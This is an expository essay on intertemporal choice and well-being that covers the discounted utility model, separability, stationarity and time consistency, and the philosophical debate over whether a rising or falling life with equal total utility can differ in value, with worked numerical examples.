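# Preferences over the shape of utility through time, and whether a rational agent's preferences can be assumed stable

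## What utility over time means, and the two questions

An intertemporal choice is one whose good and bad effects come at different times, such as saving for retirement or going to the dentist now rather than next year. Economists usually model these choices by giving each period of a person's life a number for how well it goes, reducing the numbers for later periods more, and adding them up. The best plan is the one with the highest total.

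This procedure rests on two assumptions. The first is that only the sum matters, so that, apart from discounting, it makes no difference whether a life improves, declines or fluctuates. The second is that the person doing the ranking keeps wanting the same things. Many people seem to violate both assumptions, but economists and philosophers still disagree about whether a rational person could.

### Preference and utility

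The entry *Preferences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, unlike the claim that one thing really is better than another, and comparative because it involves at least two things, unlike a mere liking. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee, or a short illness now to a long one later. If an agent can compare any two of a finite set of options, and prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, then we can give each option a number so that the option she prefers always has the higher number. This assignment of numbers is a utility function.

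Economists once used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure, and explained preferences by saying that people prefer what pleases them more. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Economists then started from preferences instead and derived utility numbers from them.

Both meanings matter for choices over time, so they need separate names. *Momentary utility* is how well things go for an agent in one period, judged by that period alone. *Decision utility* is a number that represents what the agent prefers, all things considered, and it does not have to measure any feeling. Someone who spends a miserable night beside a friend's hospital bed has low momentary utility that night, but may still prefer the plan that includes it to every alternative.

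A *utility profile*, or path, is the ordered list of momentary utilities over all periods. The profile (1, 2, 3), for example, starts low and rises. The entries are utilities, not incomes, so they already reflect the fact that an extra thousand dollars usually does less for someone who has plenty. Because of that fact, a person may well prefer a steady salary to an erratic one without caring at all about the shape of her utility. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a critical review of the standard model, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) note that a preference about patterns of utility makes sense only if one reads the numbers literally, as well-being in each period. They think most economists read them that way.

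Adding utility across periods also requires what economists call a cardinal scale, on which the size of a difference has meaning. For example, the profiles (2, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 3) both sum to 6. Squaring every entry keeps the periods in the same order from worst to best, but the sums become 12 and 18.

### The discounted utility model

The standard model scores a profile of *n* periods, seen from the first, as

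U = u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + … + δⁿ⁻¹uₙ

Here u₁ is the momentary utility of the first period, u₂ that of the second, and so on. U is a decision utility, meaning that the agent prefers whichever profile has the higher U. The discount factor δ (delta) is the weight of the next period relative to the present one. Frederick and colleagues write it as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 percent per period. Because the same factor applies at every step, the weights shrink at a constant rate.

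Four profiles with the same total illustrate the formula. With a factor of 0.9, the weights on the three periods are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the rising profile (1, 2, 3) scores 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23.

| Profile | Shape | δ = 1 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | rising | 6 | 5.23 | 6.83 |
| (3, 2, 1) | falling | 6 | 5.61 | 6.41 |
| (2, 2, 2) | flat | 6 | 5.42 | 6.62 |
| (3, 0, 3) | fluctuating | 6 | 5.43 | 6.63 |

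With a discount factor of 0.9, the falling profile ranks first and the rising one last. The order is the same for any factor δ below 1, and the falling profile leads the rising one by 2(1 − δ²), which is positive for all such δ. In longer lives too, swapping two neighbouring periods raises the score whenever the worse one came first. So an agent who prefers (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 1) cannot be a discounter of this kind, however patient.

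*Delayed gratification, spread and variation*, a chapter of Jason Collins's online text on behavioural economics, gives an everyday example. Someone has a sunny weekend, with one day for the beach (utility 20) and one for studying (utility 10). With a discount factor of 0.8 applied to the second day, beach first scores 20 + 8 = 28 and study first scores 10 + 16 = 26. An agent who discounts this way always takes the treat first, but many people would rather get the studying done first.

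A factor above 1 would give the right ranking, with the rising profile at the top, as the last column of the table shows. But an agent with a factor of 1.1 would also give up 10 units of utility today for 9.5 tomorrow, since 9.5 × 1.1 is 10.45, and someone can like improvement without being willing to make that trade. Such an agent also always has a reason to put pleasures off, perhaps forever. Frederick and colleagues are less worried about endless postponement than some economists have been, because the usual argument for it assumes an infinite lifespan and utility that rises roughly in proportion to consumption. The objection about trading 10 units for 9.5 doesn't depend on either assumption.

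No discount factor suits an agent who prefers steady utility, either. The flat profile's score always lies between those of the rising and falling profiles, or equals both when δ is 1, so it is never strictly the highest. The fluctuating profile beats the flat one by exactly (1 − δ)², which is positive for every factor except 1. The formula responds only to when utility arrives, not to whether it fluctuates. If the good spell had come in the middle, as in (1, 4, 1), the flat profile would have won by the same margin.

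An agent who cares about shape can still have a utility function. Suppose she adds up the momentary utilities and subtracts half a point for every unit by which utility drops from one period to the next. Her scores for the four profiles, in the table's order, are 6, 5, 6 and 4.5. This scoring rule is a valid decision utility that ranks all profiles without cycles, though it isn't a sum of separate contributions from each period.

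### Separability, stationarity and time consistency

Such an agent gives up *separability*, the condition that the ranking of what happens in some periods does not depend on what happens in the others. Take someone who dislikes changes of fortune. If the third period will be good, she prefers (1, 3, 3) to (3, 1, 3), because it has one change instead of two. If the third period will be bad, she prefers (3, 1, 1) to (1, 3, 1) for the same reason. So her ranking of what happens in the first two periods depends on the third. Separability matters here because, by a theorem of Gérard Debreu's, it is essentially what allows a ranking to take the form of a sum. Wolfgang Schwarz explains this in *Separability*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

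In an example from Frederick and colleagues, whether a person wants Italian or Thai food tonight plausibly depends on what she ate last night. But the reason may be that she would enjoy a second plate of pasta less, in which case her momentary utility would be lower and the sum can include that difference. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* gives an example that rules out this explanation. A diner would enjoy fish just as much on the second night as on the first, but still doesn't want it twice in a row. She has a preference about the pattern of her meals, and it is hard to see what is irrational about it.

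*Stationarity* means that the ranking of two plans stays the same when both are delayed equally. The discounted utility formula guarantees this because a delay of *k* periods multiplies both scores by the same δᵏ. People often violate stationarity. For example, someone may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow but, on the same day, prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

This person hasn't changed her mind yet, because a change of mind involves preferences on two different dates. An agent is *time consistent* if, with no new information, she still wants to carry out the plan she made earlier. If on day 30 she turns down the $100 and waits for the $110, she is time consistent, whatever she chose on day 0. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) distinguishes this property from stationarity by introducing a third, time invariance, which means that the agent ranks options by their distance from the present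 in the same way on every date. Any two of these properties imply the third. Anyone who predicts that the person in the example will reverse her choice is therefore assuming time invariance, usually without saying so.

Schwarz (2017), in *Time consistency and stationarity*, gives a harmless case in which stationarity fails but time consistency holds. A man likes a glass of wine now and then, but not on consecutive days. He had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so he wants one today. He knows he will have wine on day 9, so he wants none on day 10. This violates stationarity, but his preferences are time-consistent because he will still want none when day 10 comes. His ranking of a future option depends on what has already happened to him by then, which is known as *history dependence*.

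### Where the formula came from

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted utility formula in 1937, in a five-page article. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet 2021) shows that he wanted to measure utility, not to prescribe how people should plan their lives. He proposed to work out a person's utility function from how she spreads her spending over time, and discounting was a step in that procedure. He assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity", assumed that the person's tastes don't change, and called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a discounted total of this kind. He also denied that utility in his sense had any connection with welfare, and thought it absurd that such an exercise might influence ethical judgments of policy.

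The formula caught on anyway. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, with some help from Tjalling Koopmans, who derived it from a set of axioms in 1960 but did not argue that it was psychologically or normatively plausible. It came to be seen as a rule of reason chiefly because of a result from the 1950s by Robert Strotz linking constant discounting to time consistency. The model's inventor gave no argument for treating it as a standard of rationality, so the case for doing so has to rest on later arguments.

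### Two questions

One question is whether an agent can rationally care about more than a profile's total utility. On the *additive view*, a profile's value is the sum of its momentary utilities, possibly weighted by date. Opponents hold that the order or spread of good and bad times can also matter.

Whether an agent's preferences stay the same over time is a separate question. A woman who prefers an improving career to a declining one at twenty, at forty and at sixty rejects the additive view, but her preferences have not changed. Conversely, an agent can add up utilities using a constant discount factor at each date and still be time inconsistent, because the factor itself changes between dates. Suppose he uses an annual factor of 0.9 this year and 0.7 next year. This year he prefers 12 units in two years to 10 units in one, since 9.72 is more than 9. A year later, the 10 units are available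 immediately and the 12 units, still a year away, are worth only 8.4 to him, so he takes the 10.

Some cases are hard to assign to either question. A single fixed ranking of whole weeks explains why the wine drinker refuses on Tuesday what he accepted on Monday, even though his preferences seem to have changed. Frederick and colleagues similarly recommend treating habits as dependence between periods rather than as a shift in the utility function. But they also say that most economists would admit that people's preferences do change over time, and assume constancy because it makes the analysis easier.

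A person's choices can change while what she fundamentally wants stays the same. Suppose a commuter wants to be on time, and that arriving on time is worth 10 to her and arriving late 0. If the bus is punctual 80 percent of the time and the train 60 percent, their expected utilities (value multiplied by probability) are 8 and 6, so she takes the bus. Then she learns that a new timetable has made the train punctual 90 percent of the time, which raises its expected utility to 9, and she switches. Her preference for the bus derived from her wish to be punctual together with her beliefs about the bus and the train. A *fundamental preference* is one that does not derive from another preference together with beliefs about the facts. In this example, her fundamental preference is for punctuality, and it has not changed.

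Suppose instead that the timetable never changes, but after some years she starts to dislike noise more than lateness. She switches to the train because it is quieter, which she always knew. This is a change in fundamental preference, because she now values the outcomes differently and no new fact explains the switch.

News can also cause this deeper kind of change. If she reads about a bus crash and stops liking buses, while believing them no more dangerous than before, the report caused the change without giving her a reason based on anything she already wanted. An observer who sees only that she used to take the bus and now takes the train cannot tell which of these changes happened.

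## The case that only the total counts

Philosophers mostly discuss the additive view as a claim about well-being, or how good a life is for the person who lives it. They call momentary utility "momentary well-being" and the value of the whole profile "lifetime well-being". If the additive view is right, someone who chooses between two lives purely for her own sake and doesn't discount has no reason to prefer (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 1).

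### Equal concern for every part of a life

The best-known support for the view comes from the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Bramble quotes this line in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* beside a similar principle of John Rawls's. A toothache next year will hurt as much as one today, so a prudent person who is certain of both gives them the same weight. The principle also rules out discounting, so the discount factor is 1 and the rising, falling, flat and fluctuating profiles compared earlier all total 6.

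Sidgwick (1907) also had a theory of what is good that leaves little room for anything except a sum. *The Methods of Ethics* identifies a person's ultimate good with desirable feeling, and makes the person who has a feeling, at the time she has it, the final judge of how desirable it is. If he is right, Wednesday can bring more good or bad feelings but can't change how good Tuesday was, and nothing is good besides the feelings.

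Without some such theory, equal concern does not imply that only the total counts. On a modest reading, Sidgwick's principle means that a pleasure's date is not in itself a reason to count it for more or less. Someone who prefers a life that improves can agree, since she cares about the direction of her life, not about dates. On a stronger reading, the principle means that rearranging the good and bad periods of a life never makes it better or worse. This contradicts her view but gives no argument against it.

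Even the stronger reading allows rules other than addition. Suppose an agent scores a sequence of periods by taking the total utility and subtracting half the gap between her best and worst periods. Rearranging the periods doesn't change her score, yet she prefers (2, 2, 2), which scores 6, to (3, 0, 3), which has the same total but scores 4.5. A follower of Sidgwick also needs separability to derive addition.

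### The additivity theorem

Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, worked out what separability implies, and economists usually credit the result to him and to W. M. Gorman. Suppose an agent can rank all profiles without cycles, that small changes in a profile make only small differences to her, and that at least three periods matter. Suppose also that her preferences are separable. Then there are functions V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, one for each period, such that she always prefers the profile with the higher value of

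V₁(u₁) + V₂(u₂) + V₃(u₃) + …

The converse holds too: anyone who ranks profiles by such a sum has separable preferences.

Debreu's proof uses a result about three families of parallel lines in a plane, but building a scale of equal steps also shows why the theorem holds. Start from the profile (0, 0, 0) and take a rise from 0 to 1 in the first period as the unit. Find the level *a* in the second period that makes the agent indifferent between (1, 0, 0) and (0, *a*, 0). Then find the higher level *b* that makes her indifferent between (1, *a*, 0) and (0, *b*, 0). The rises from 0 to *a* and from *a* to *b* each match the unit, so each counts as one step. Finally, find the level *c* in the third period that makes her indifferent between (0, 0, *c*) and (1, 0, 0).

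The rod is useful only if the steps it marks off in the second period are also equal when measured against the third, and separability ensures that they are. The agent is indifferent between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, *c*), which have the same second period, so she must stay indifferent if that period changes to *a* in both, making (1, *a*, 0) as good as (0, *a*, *c*). But (1, *a*, 0) is also as good as (0, *b*, 0), so the step from *a* to *b* is worth the same as the step from 0 to *c* in the third period, just as the step from 0 to *a* was. All the periods therefore share one scale, and a profile's score is the total number of steps across them. A smaller unit makes the score more precise.

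With only two periods, there is no third to compare them against, so separability means little more than that extra utility in one period is an improvement whatever the other contains. Someone who prefers utility to rise over time can accept that. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this condition weak separability. The theorem requires strong separability, which also covers comparisons where several periods change at once.

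The agent from the first section subtracts half a point for every unit by which utility drops. Her preferences are weakly separable, because an extra unit in any period adds one point and subtracts at most half a point by steepening the fall that follows. They aren't strongly separable, because a peak in the middle of life is worth less to her if a collapse follows. If the third period will be 5, she prefers (0, 5, 5), which scores 10, to (2, 2, 5), which scores 9. But if the third period will be 0, she prefers (2, 2, 0), which scores 3, to (0, 5, 0), which scores 2.5.

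Strong separability is therefore the only premise she must reject. She could keep it only by giving later periods more weight, which brings back the problems of a discount factor above 1.

The theorem also does not specify the functions V₁, V₂ and V₃. An agent who adds up the square roots of her momentary utilities has separable preferences and gives every date equal weight, but she prefers a steady life to a fluctuating one with the same total.

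| Scoring rule | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (3, 0, 3) | Order irrelevant? | Strongly separable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | yes | yes |
| Sum of square roots | 4.15 | 4.15 | 4.24 | 3.46 | yes | yes |
| Sum less half the gap between best and worst | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | yes | no |
| Sum less half of all drops | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | no | no |

So the additive view needs one more premise, that a unit of momentary utility counts equally whether the period is otherwise good or bad.

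Separability is quite plausible for someone who cares only about pleasure. Once the numbers for each day include the effects of memory, boredom and anticipation, it is hard to see why the worth of a pleasant week in June should depend on how pleasant March was. Someone who prefers improvement will answer that this is exactly the kind of dependence she has in mind. In *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, Mongin and Pivato (2015) extend the result to cases where some combinations of levels are impossible. They remark that it can be read either as a characterisation of the additive form or as an impossibility theorem, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either reading.

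### Whether the rising life was happier all along

Many people say they would rather have the rising life. An additive theorist can reply that the lives they imagine do not have equal totals. Someone whose life keeps improving has things to look forward to, feels relief when the bad years end, and may be proud of having come through them. Suppose each step up adds half a unit for relief or pride, and each step down subtracts half a unit for regret. Then the lives that looked like (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) are really (1, 2.5, 3.5) and (3, 1.5, 0.5), with totals of 7 and 5, so people who prefer the rising life prefer the larger total.

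Hersch and Weltman's *It's Not the Slope that Matters* reports an argument by Fred Feldman, who defends the hedonist view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. If a person notices the direction of her life, she will take pleasure or displeasure in it, and those feelings belong in the total. Adding a bonus for the shape as well would count the same thing twice, like a flat-hunter who gives points for a good location and then more points for the short commute. If she never notices the direction, it is implausible that it affected how well her life went.

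The obvious reply is that the example stipulates equal totals with all these feelings included. If relief adds half a unit in middle age, then middle age must have been half a unit worse in other ways. In *Well-Being and Time*, the source of the standard example of a rising and a declining life, Velleman considers the objection that readers tacitly reject this stipulation. He doubts that they do, because people explaining their preference would say that a life that gets better is, other things equal, better than one that gets worse, not that the pleasures of old age are more intense than those of childhood.

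That is some evidence, but people are often wrong about why they prefer something, and a stipulation about a whole life is easier to write down than to imagine. But Feldman's claim about unnoticed trends depends on his hedonism. Anyone who thinks that a successfully deceived husband has a worse life than he believes already accepts that unnoticed facts can matter. The redescription argument plausibly explains how someone could prefer the rising life by mistake, but it does not show that everyone who prefers it has made that mistake.

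Hersch and Weltman offer another explanation, which doesn't depend on hidden feelings. They imagine two versions of Benjamin Button, the Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger. One lives through stages worth 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 in that order and the other lives through the same stages in reverse, so both lives total 52. At any point after the start, the one whose life is rising has more to come. The same is true of the shorter profiles. After one period, (1, 2, 3) has 5 units left and (3, 2, 1) has 3; after two periods the figures are 3 and 1. So a person who imagines herself partway through will want the rising life because she wants more utility from then on and disregards the past.

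This explanation is better than Feldman's in one respect, since it works even if the reader obeys the stipulation perfectly. But it does not apply to someone who compares the complete lives from outside. A parent choosing between the profiles for a newborn would see 6 units ahead in both. If she still chose the rising one, an additive theorist would need another explanation.

Hersch and Weltman also describe a genie who offers to change the past, replacing five years of suffering with five happy ones. As they say, it would be odd for a person who is happy now to refuse because the change would flatten her upward slope. But almost no one who prefers rising paths has to refuse. The agent who subtracts half a point for each unit of decline would gladly exchange (1, 1, 3) for (3, 3, 3), since her score goes from 5 to 9. The example is a problem only for someone who would give up any amount of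 utility for a better shape.

In *The Trajectory of a Life*, Cahn and Vitrano deny that most people find the rising life better when the examples are realistic. Philosopher A publishes a celebrated book within ten years of finishing a doctorate, gets a post at a prestigious university, and never again writes anything as good. Philosopher B struggles for decades at a little-known college and becomes an international star near retirement. Cahn and Vitrano doubt that readers would choose B's life. They add that most athletes and film actors succeed early, and ask whether students would turn down such a career for that reason.

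Their explanation is that early success gives a person something to enjoy for the rest of her life, even if the satisfaction fades, while late success leaves her only a few years to enjoy it. They therefore call the assumption of equal happiness unrealistic. This usefully corrects Feldman's argument by showing that memory can add to the total of a declining life, just as hope adds to that of a rising one. But the examples are weak evidence about shape. If A's career is worth (3, 2.5, 2) and B's (1, 1, 3), the totals are 7.5 and 5, and even someone who moderately dislikes decline would choose A.

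### Utilities defined so that they add up

A stronger defence concerns what the numbers mean. Philosophers associate it with John Broome, who wrote *Weighing Lives* (2004). In a passage that Bramble quotes, Broome defines a person's well-being at a time as how well her life goes at that time, counting everything that is good or bad for her then. This definition leaves the scale open. One way to choose a scale is to use the person's ranking of whole lives. If a certain improvement in one year exactly makes up for losing one unit in each of two other years, then by definition it is worth two units. Utilities measured this way add up because the theorist chose the scale to make them do so.

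This is legitimate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that if the possible levels are fine-grained enough, only one scale lets us represent the agent's preferences by adding utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. The agent who adds up square roots is then adding utilities in the ordinary way, and the original numbers were on the wrong scale. On the right one, a period at level 3 is worth only about 1.73 times as much as a period at level 1. So this sort of preference for steadiness is no objection to the additive view.

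The additive view is still not true by definition, as long as the utility of a period depends only on what happens in that period. The agent who dislikes decline prefers (0, 5, 5) to (2, 2, 5), so on any additive scale V₁(0) + V₂(5) must be greater than V₁(2) + V₂(2). But she also prefers (2, 2, 0) to (0, 5, 0), which requires the opposite. No scale can satisfy both conditions. The substantive part of the additive view is therefore what Broome calls the separability of times, which choosing a scale can't establish.

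The view that only the total counts becomes empty if a period's utility can depend on anything that happens at other times. One could judge a life of three periods as a whole, by any rule, and credit each period with a third of the result. The utilities would then always add up to the value of the life, even for someone who cares only about improvement. Velleman considers and rejects working backwards from the whole life in this way, because people already have an idea of how well someone is doing at a particular moment. A man in the miserable last years of a declining life is doing badly, whatever utility an equal share would assign to those years.

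Another repair is to add decline to the list of things the agent cares about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that when preferences over a list fail to be separable, the list may have left out something that matters. With decline added, the score of the agent who dislikes it is the sum of the three utilities and a penalty. But the penalty belongs to no single period, and it can't vary while the three utilities stay the same. Her score is therefore not a sum over times, and she still doesn't hold the additive view.

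Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, proposes a more moderate dependence between periods. He thinks the relationships between events affect well-being by changing how good the individual moments are. Winning the Heisman Trophy, the top award in American college football, is better for a player who has trained for years than for someone who wanders into the ceremony and wins. If so, an additive theorist can count the value of a life's shape without adding anything to the total of its moments.

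In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown replies that Dorsey's example doesn't show what the additive view requires, which is that such relations affect the value of a life *only* through its moments. The view also requires later events to change how well off someone was earlier. Brown imagines the trophy winner behaving so insufferably at a celebration a year later that he loses all his friends. It is hard to believe that this made him worse off at the moment he received the trophy, or that nobody can know how well a person is doing until her life is over.

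Brown then returns to the two lives with equal totals. If the totals left out the value of the relations between events, including it makes them unequal, so the example is no longer one of equal totals. If they already included it, the additive view implies that the lives are equally good, which people who prefer the rising life deny. An additive theorist can accept either result, but must then stop claiming to have captured their preference. To keep the view substantive, the theorist must say that the preference is a mistake when the totals really are equal.

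### When a life's shape is good for someone

*When the Shape of a Life Matters* (Campbell 2014) examines a reason to think it is a mistake to care about the shape of a life. It is natural to suppose that everything good or bad for a person is good or bad for her at some time, as a headache is bad for her while it lasts. But it is hard to say when it is good for her that her life gets better over time.

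Suppose the rise in (1, 2, 3) is worth an extra unit, which she receives in the last period. Momentary utility covers everything that is good for her at the time, so the 3 either includes this unit or leaves it out. If it includes the unit, the profile has its shape partly because having that shape benefits her. If it leaves the unit out, her true profile is (1, 2, 4), and she never had the profile that was supposed to benefit her. Campbell's own example is a man who thinks it would be good to have exactly the same curve of well-being as Charlie Chaplin, and the same problem arises for Chaplin himself.

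One might answer that the shape is good for her, but at no particular time. Campbell counts Broome among the philosophers who have been open to such goods, but Campbell himself finds them hard to make sense of. He imagines receiving a note from a trusted source about a serious harm that is not bad for him at any time, past, present or future. He thinks a person might, on reflection, reasonably decide not to mind such a harm.

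Campbell argues that the shape of the complete utility curve does not matter, but he allows that a trend in particular goods, such as happiness and knowledge, can matter. A steady decline in these goods would be slightly bad for someone at every moment of her life, even during a happy childhood. It would therefore lower her utility at each moment, so the additive view can count it. This requires accepting that a child can be worse off because of what will happen to her decades later.

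I think the best reply denies that the value of a whole must show up in one of its parts.

Velleman distinguishes how a person is faring at a moment, which depends on that moment, from how well a longer stretch of her life has gone, which also depends on how its parts fit together. A rise matters only to how well the longer stretch has gone. Sidgwick defended the sum against a similar complaint. Critics said that a sum of pleasures couldn't be the chief good because nobody ever possesses it all at once. Sidgwick answered that people live in time, so it is no surprise if their good comes in successive parts.

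An additive theorist can still point out that the rise as a whole has no date, unlike each part of a sum. But this shows only that the rise is not a further item in the sum, and those who value the rise never claimed it was. Campbell's note is also easy to dismiss partly because it mentions no alternative. If the reader learned from it that she would have the declining version of her life when she could have had the improving one, she might well mind, even if she couldn't name a day on which she would be worse off. The objection about dates has even less force against preferences, since a diner who doesn't want fish two nights in a row need not say on which night the variety benefits her.

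Bramble would remove the problem altogether by denying that people have well-being at particular times. On his view, only whole lives go well or badly for people. We would then no longer have to say when a benefit occurs, but this is little help to someone defending a preference for rising utility, because the view leaves no momentary utilities that could rise.

### What the additive view needs from atomism

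The additive view belongs to a family of positions that philosophers call atomism about lifetime well-being. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, a paper in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2025, divides atomism into three claims, which he takes from Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*:

- Priority: well-being at a moment is more basic than well-being over longer periods, and does not derive from it.
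- Internalism: how well off someone is at a time depends only on what that time is like in itself.
- Neutrality: the order of the moments makes no difference to the value of the whole.

A holist is anyone who rejects at least one of these. Velleman keeps internalism and gives up neutrality, while Dorsey does the reverse.

The additive view doesn't need priority, because a life's value can equal a sum whichever side of the equation explains the other. A theorist who derives the scale of momentary utility from the ranking of whole lives relies on this. The view does need internalism to exclude a concern for shape, since utilities can add up without it, as they do when each period gets an equal share of the life's value. Defining momentary utility as how well a period goes, judged by that period alone, builds internalism in. Hersch and Weltman, in *A New Well-Being Atomism*, try to loosen this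 requirement with a "comprehensive" momentary well-being that includes relations between times, so they have to answer Brown's question about which totals the example holds equal.

Neutrality is necessary only for the unweighted sum, since a discounter cares about order and still adds. It is also not sufficient. The agent who subtracts half the gap between her best and worst periods ignores order, but she doesn't just add. Someone who averages her momentary utilities also ignores order, but sees no gain in living twice as long at the same level. The missing premise is again separability, which is not among the three claims.

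Fletcher's proposal shows how much atomism and the additive view can differ. He holds that well-being at the end of a life contributes more to its value than well-being at any other point, and he classifies this as a form of holism. For lives of three periods, however, the proposal is a weighted sum. If the last period counts double, (1, 2, 3) scores 9 and (3, 2, 1) scores 7, and the ranking of what happens in some periods doesn't depend on what happens in the others. This separability fails only when lives can differ in length, because a period loses its extra weight if another follows it.

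## The case that the order of good and bad times counts

Much of the recent debate about lives with equal totals goes back to an example in the American philosopher Michael Slote's 1982 essay "Goods and Lives", which compares two politicians. One spends his early career without power, gains it late, does things of great value, and dies in office with his abilities intact. The other reaches the same office young and does much good there, but soon loses power and never regains it. Slote expected most people to feel that the first man was luckier, and he took this as a sign that we prefer good things to come late in life.

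Velleman points out in *Well-Being and Time* that this preference could mean two things. High office might do a man more good at fifty-five than at thirty, perhaps because he has learned how to use it. Then the late success adds more momentary utility, and an additive theorist can agree that the first man did better. Alternatively, the two successes might add the same momentary utility, but the late one still adds more to the value of the man's life. Only the second reading conflicts with Sidgwick's equal concern for every part of a life.

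Nozick argued in *The Experience Machine* (1974) that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, because few would spend their lives plugged into a machine that supplied perfect experiences. He returned to the subject in *The Examined Life* (1989) by plotting a person's happiness against time, so that the area under the curve is the total. Someone who cared only about the total would be indifferent between a rising curve and a falling one with the same area. Nozick thought most of us would choose the rising curve, and he asked which we would want for our children.

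The question about children is a good one because the explanation in *It's Not the Slope that Matters* doesn't apply to it. A parent choosing for a newborn isn't partway through either life.

Nozick also claimed that we would give up some happiness for an upward slope, though perhaps not if the falling life had vastly more happiness in total. This goes further than using direction only to break ties. Dorsey quotes an example from Larry Temkin that shows the difference. One life has five stages of twenty years, at levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another has the same stages in reverse, so both total 250. If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252, and an additive theorist would have to call it the better life. So would anyone who used direction only to break ties, but someone with Nozick's preference could still choose the rising life.

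The agent who subtracts half a point for each unit of decline has a preference of Nozick's kind. She chooses (1, 1.5, 3), which totals 5.5, over (3, 2, 1), which totals 6 but scores 5 after the penalty for decline. She would choose (5, 4, 3) over both, since it scores 11 after the penalty.

Philosophers now mostly discuss Velleman's example of two lives. The first begins with a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and early setbacks, followed by success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The second begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, but ends in a disastrous midlife and a miserable old age. Velleman supposes that the two lives contain equal sums of momentary well-being, but thinks most people would find the first better for the person who lives it.

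He says only that this judgment about the two lives is reasonable to entertain, whereas the additive view rules it out in advance. But this argument is weaker than it looks, because an additive theorist can reply that the judgment is reasonable to entertain but false, like some mathematical conjectures. To refute the additive view, someone has to show that the judgment is true, or at least explain what would make it true.

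### Credit in the bank

Velleman supports the judgment with a second argument, which he borrows from Connie Rosati. If the value of a life were a sum, every good year of childhood would permanently raise the lowest value the life could have, and every bad year would lower the highest. But nobody who reads about a happy childhood in the opening chapters of a biography concludes that those fifteen years have already raised the minimum value of the subject's life.

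The additive view does have this consequence, but Velleman overstates it when he writes that early years could spoil or save a life forever. Suppose each year is worth between −10 and 10. Fifteen childhood years at 8 add up to 120, so after sixty more years the life's total can be anywhere from −480 to 720. With fifteen years at −8, the range is −720 to 480. Either child can have a wonderful life or a terrible one. If later years can be good or bad without limit, childhood doesn't restrict the total at all.

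The rest of Velleman's argument is that, on the additive view, nothing later can cancel the good of a happy childhood. An additive theorist accepts this and will not find it absurd. Many other people believe it too, since parents of a dying child often take comfort in the happy years she had. Velleman can fairly draw out a consequence of the view he opposes, but a reader who finds this consequence unacceptable has probably already rejected the additive view. The argument therefore does not formally beg the question, but it adds little independent evidence against that view.

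It would also prove more than most people who favor rising lives want. For the agent who dislikes decline, an extra unit of childhood happiness always adds at least half a point, whatever comes later, so she also gets credit for earlier happiness, but at a lower rate. Velleman objects to such discounted credit in Slote's view too, and prefers to say that some bad turns in a life's story may be impossible to make up for with any amount of earlier happiness. Nozick, by contrast, supposed that a large enough amount might change our choice.

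### Three explanations of the preference

Slote explains the preference by weighting some times of life more than others. Fletcher describes a version in which well-being counts most in the "prime of life", when a person is fully developed, and less in childhood and old age. This alone does not favour rising lives. If the weights for youth, prime and old age are ½, 1 and ½, then (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) both score 4. To favour the rising life, Slote needs his other suggestion, that goods count for more simply because they come later. A weight that grows with age works like a discount factor above 1 and has the same drawbacks.

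According to Fletcher, Joshua Glasgow holds that a fall from a high level of well-being to a low one is bad for a person in itself, apart from the badness of being at the low level, and that a rise from low to high is good for her in itself. Frances Kamm agrees that a rise is better, even if nothing in the later years makes up for the earlier ones.

The arithmetic of gains and losses has a surprising consequence. Suppose each unit of gain adds half a point and each unit of loss subtracts half a point. Over a whole life, the steps up and down cancel except for the difference between the last period and the first. For three periods, the score is therefore

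u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + ½(u₃ − u₁) = ½u₁ + u₂ + 1½u₃

This score is a weighted sum, so it is strongly separable. If all lives have the same length, an agent's choices between profiles scored this way cannot show whether she values improvement or just gives the last period extra weight. Choices can distinguish the two explanations if losses count for more than equal gains, as they do for the agent who penalises only decline. People who hate losing what they have may well have similar preferences to hers.

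Hersch and Weltman object that Glasgow considers the loss of good things but ignores missing out on them, which can be just as regrettable. The rising life starts without all the good things that the falling life starts with. Someone who fails to get her dream job may regret it for years, although her life never gets worse. But Glasgow can deny that missing out is as bad as losing, and many people would. Hersch and Weltman also note that he limits the value of a slope to less than the difference in utility between the first and last moments, and they think this concedes that overall well-being is what really matters. It concedes less than that, because in Temkin's example a bonus for slope far below this limit would outweigh the falling life's advantage of 2 units.

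Velleman thinks order counts because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. An election victory can end years of frustration, or it can be a piece of luck before a decline. The victory may feel the same on the night in both cases but contribute differently to how good the life is. He adds that people think it important to learn from their misfortunes. If only the sum of well-being over time mattered, someone urged to learn from a personal tragedy could reply that she would rather read a book that taught her something equally valuable. The reply sounds wrong because a lesson from the tragedy would keep it from being a total loss.

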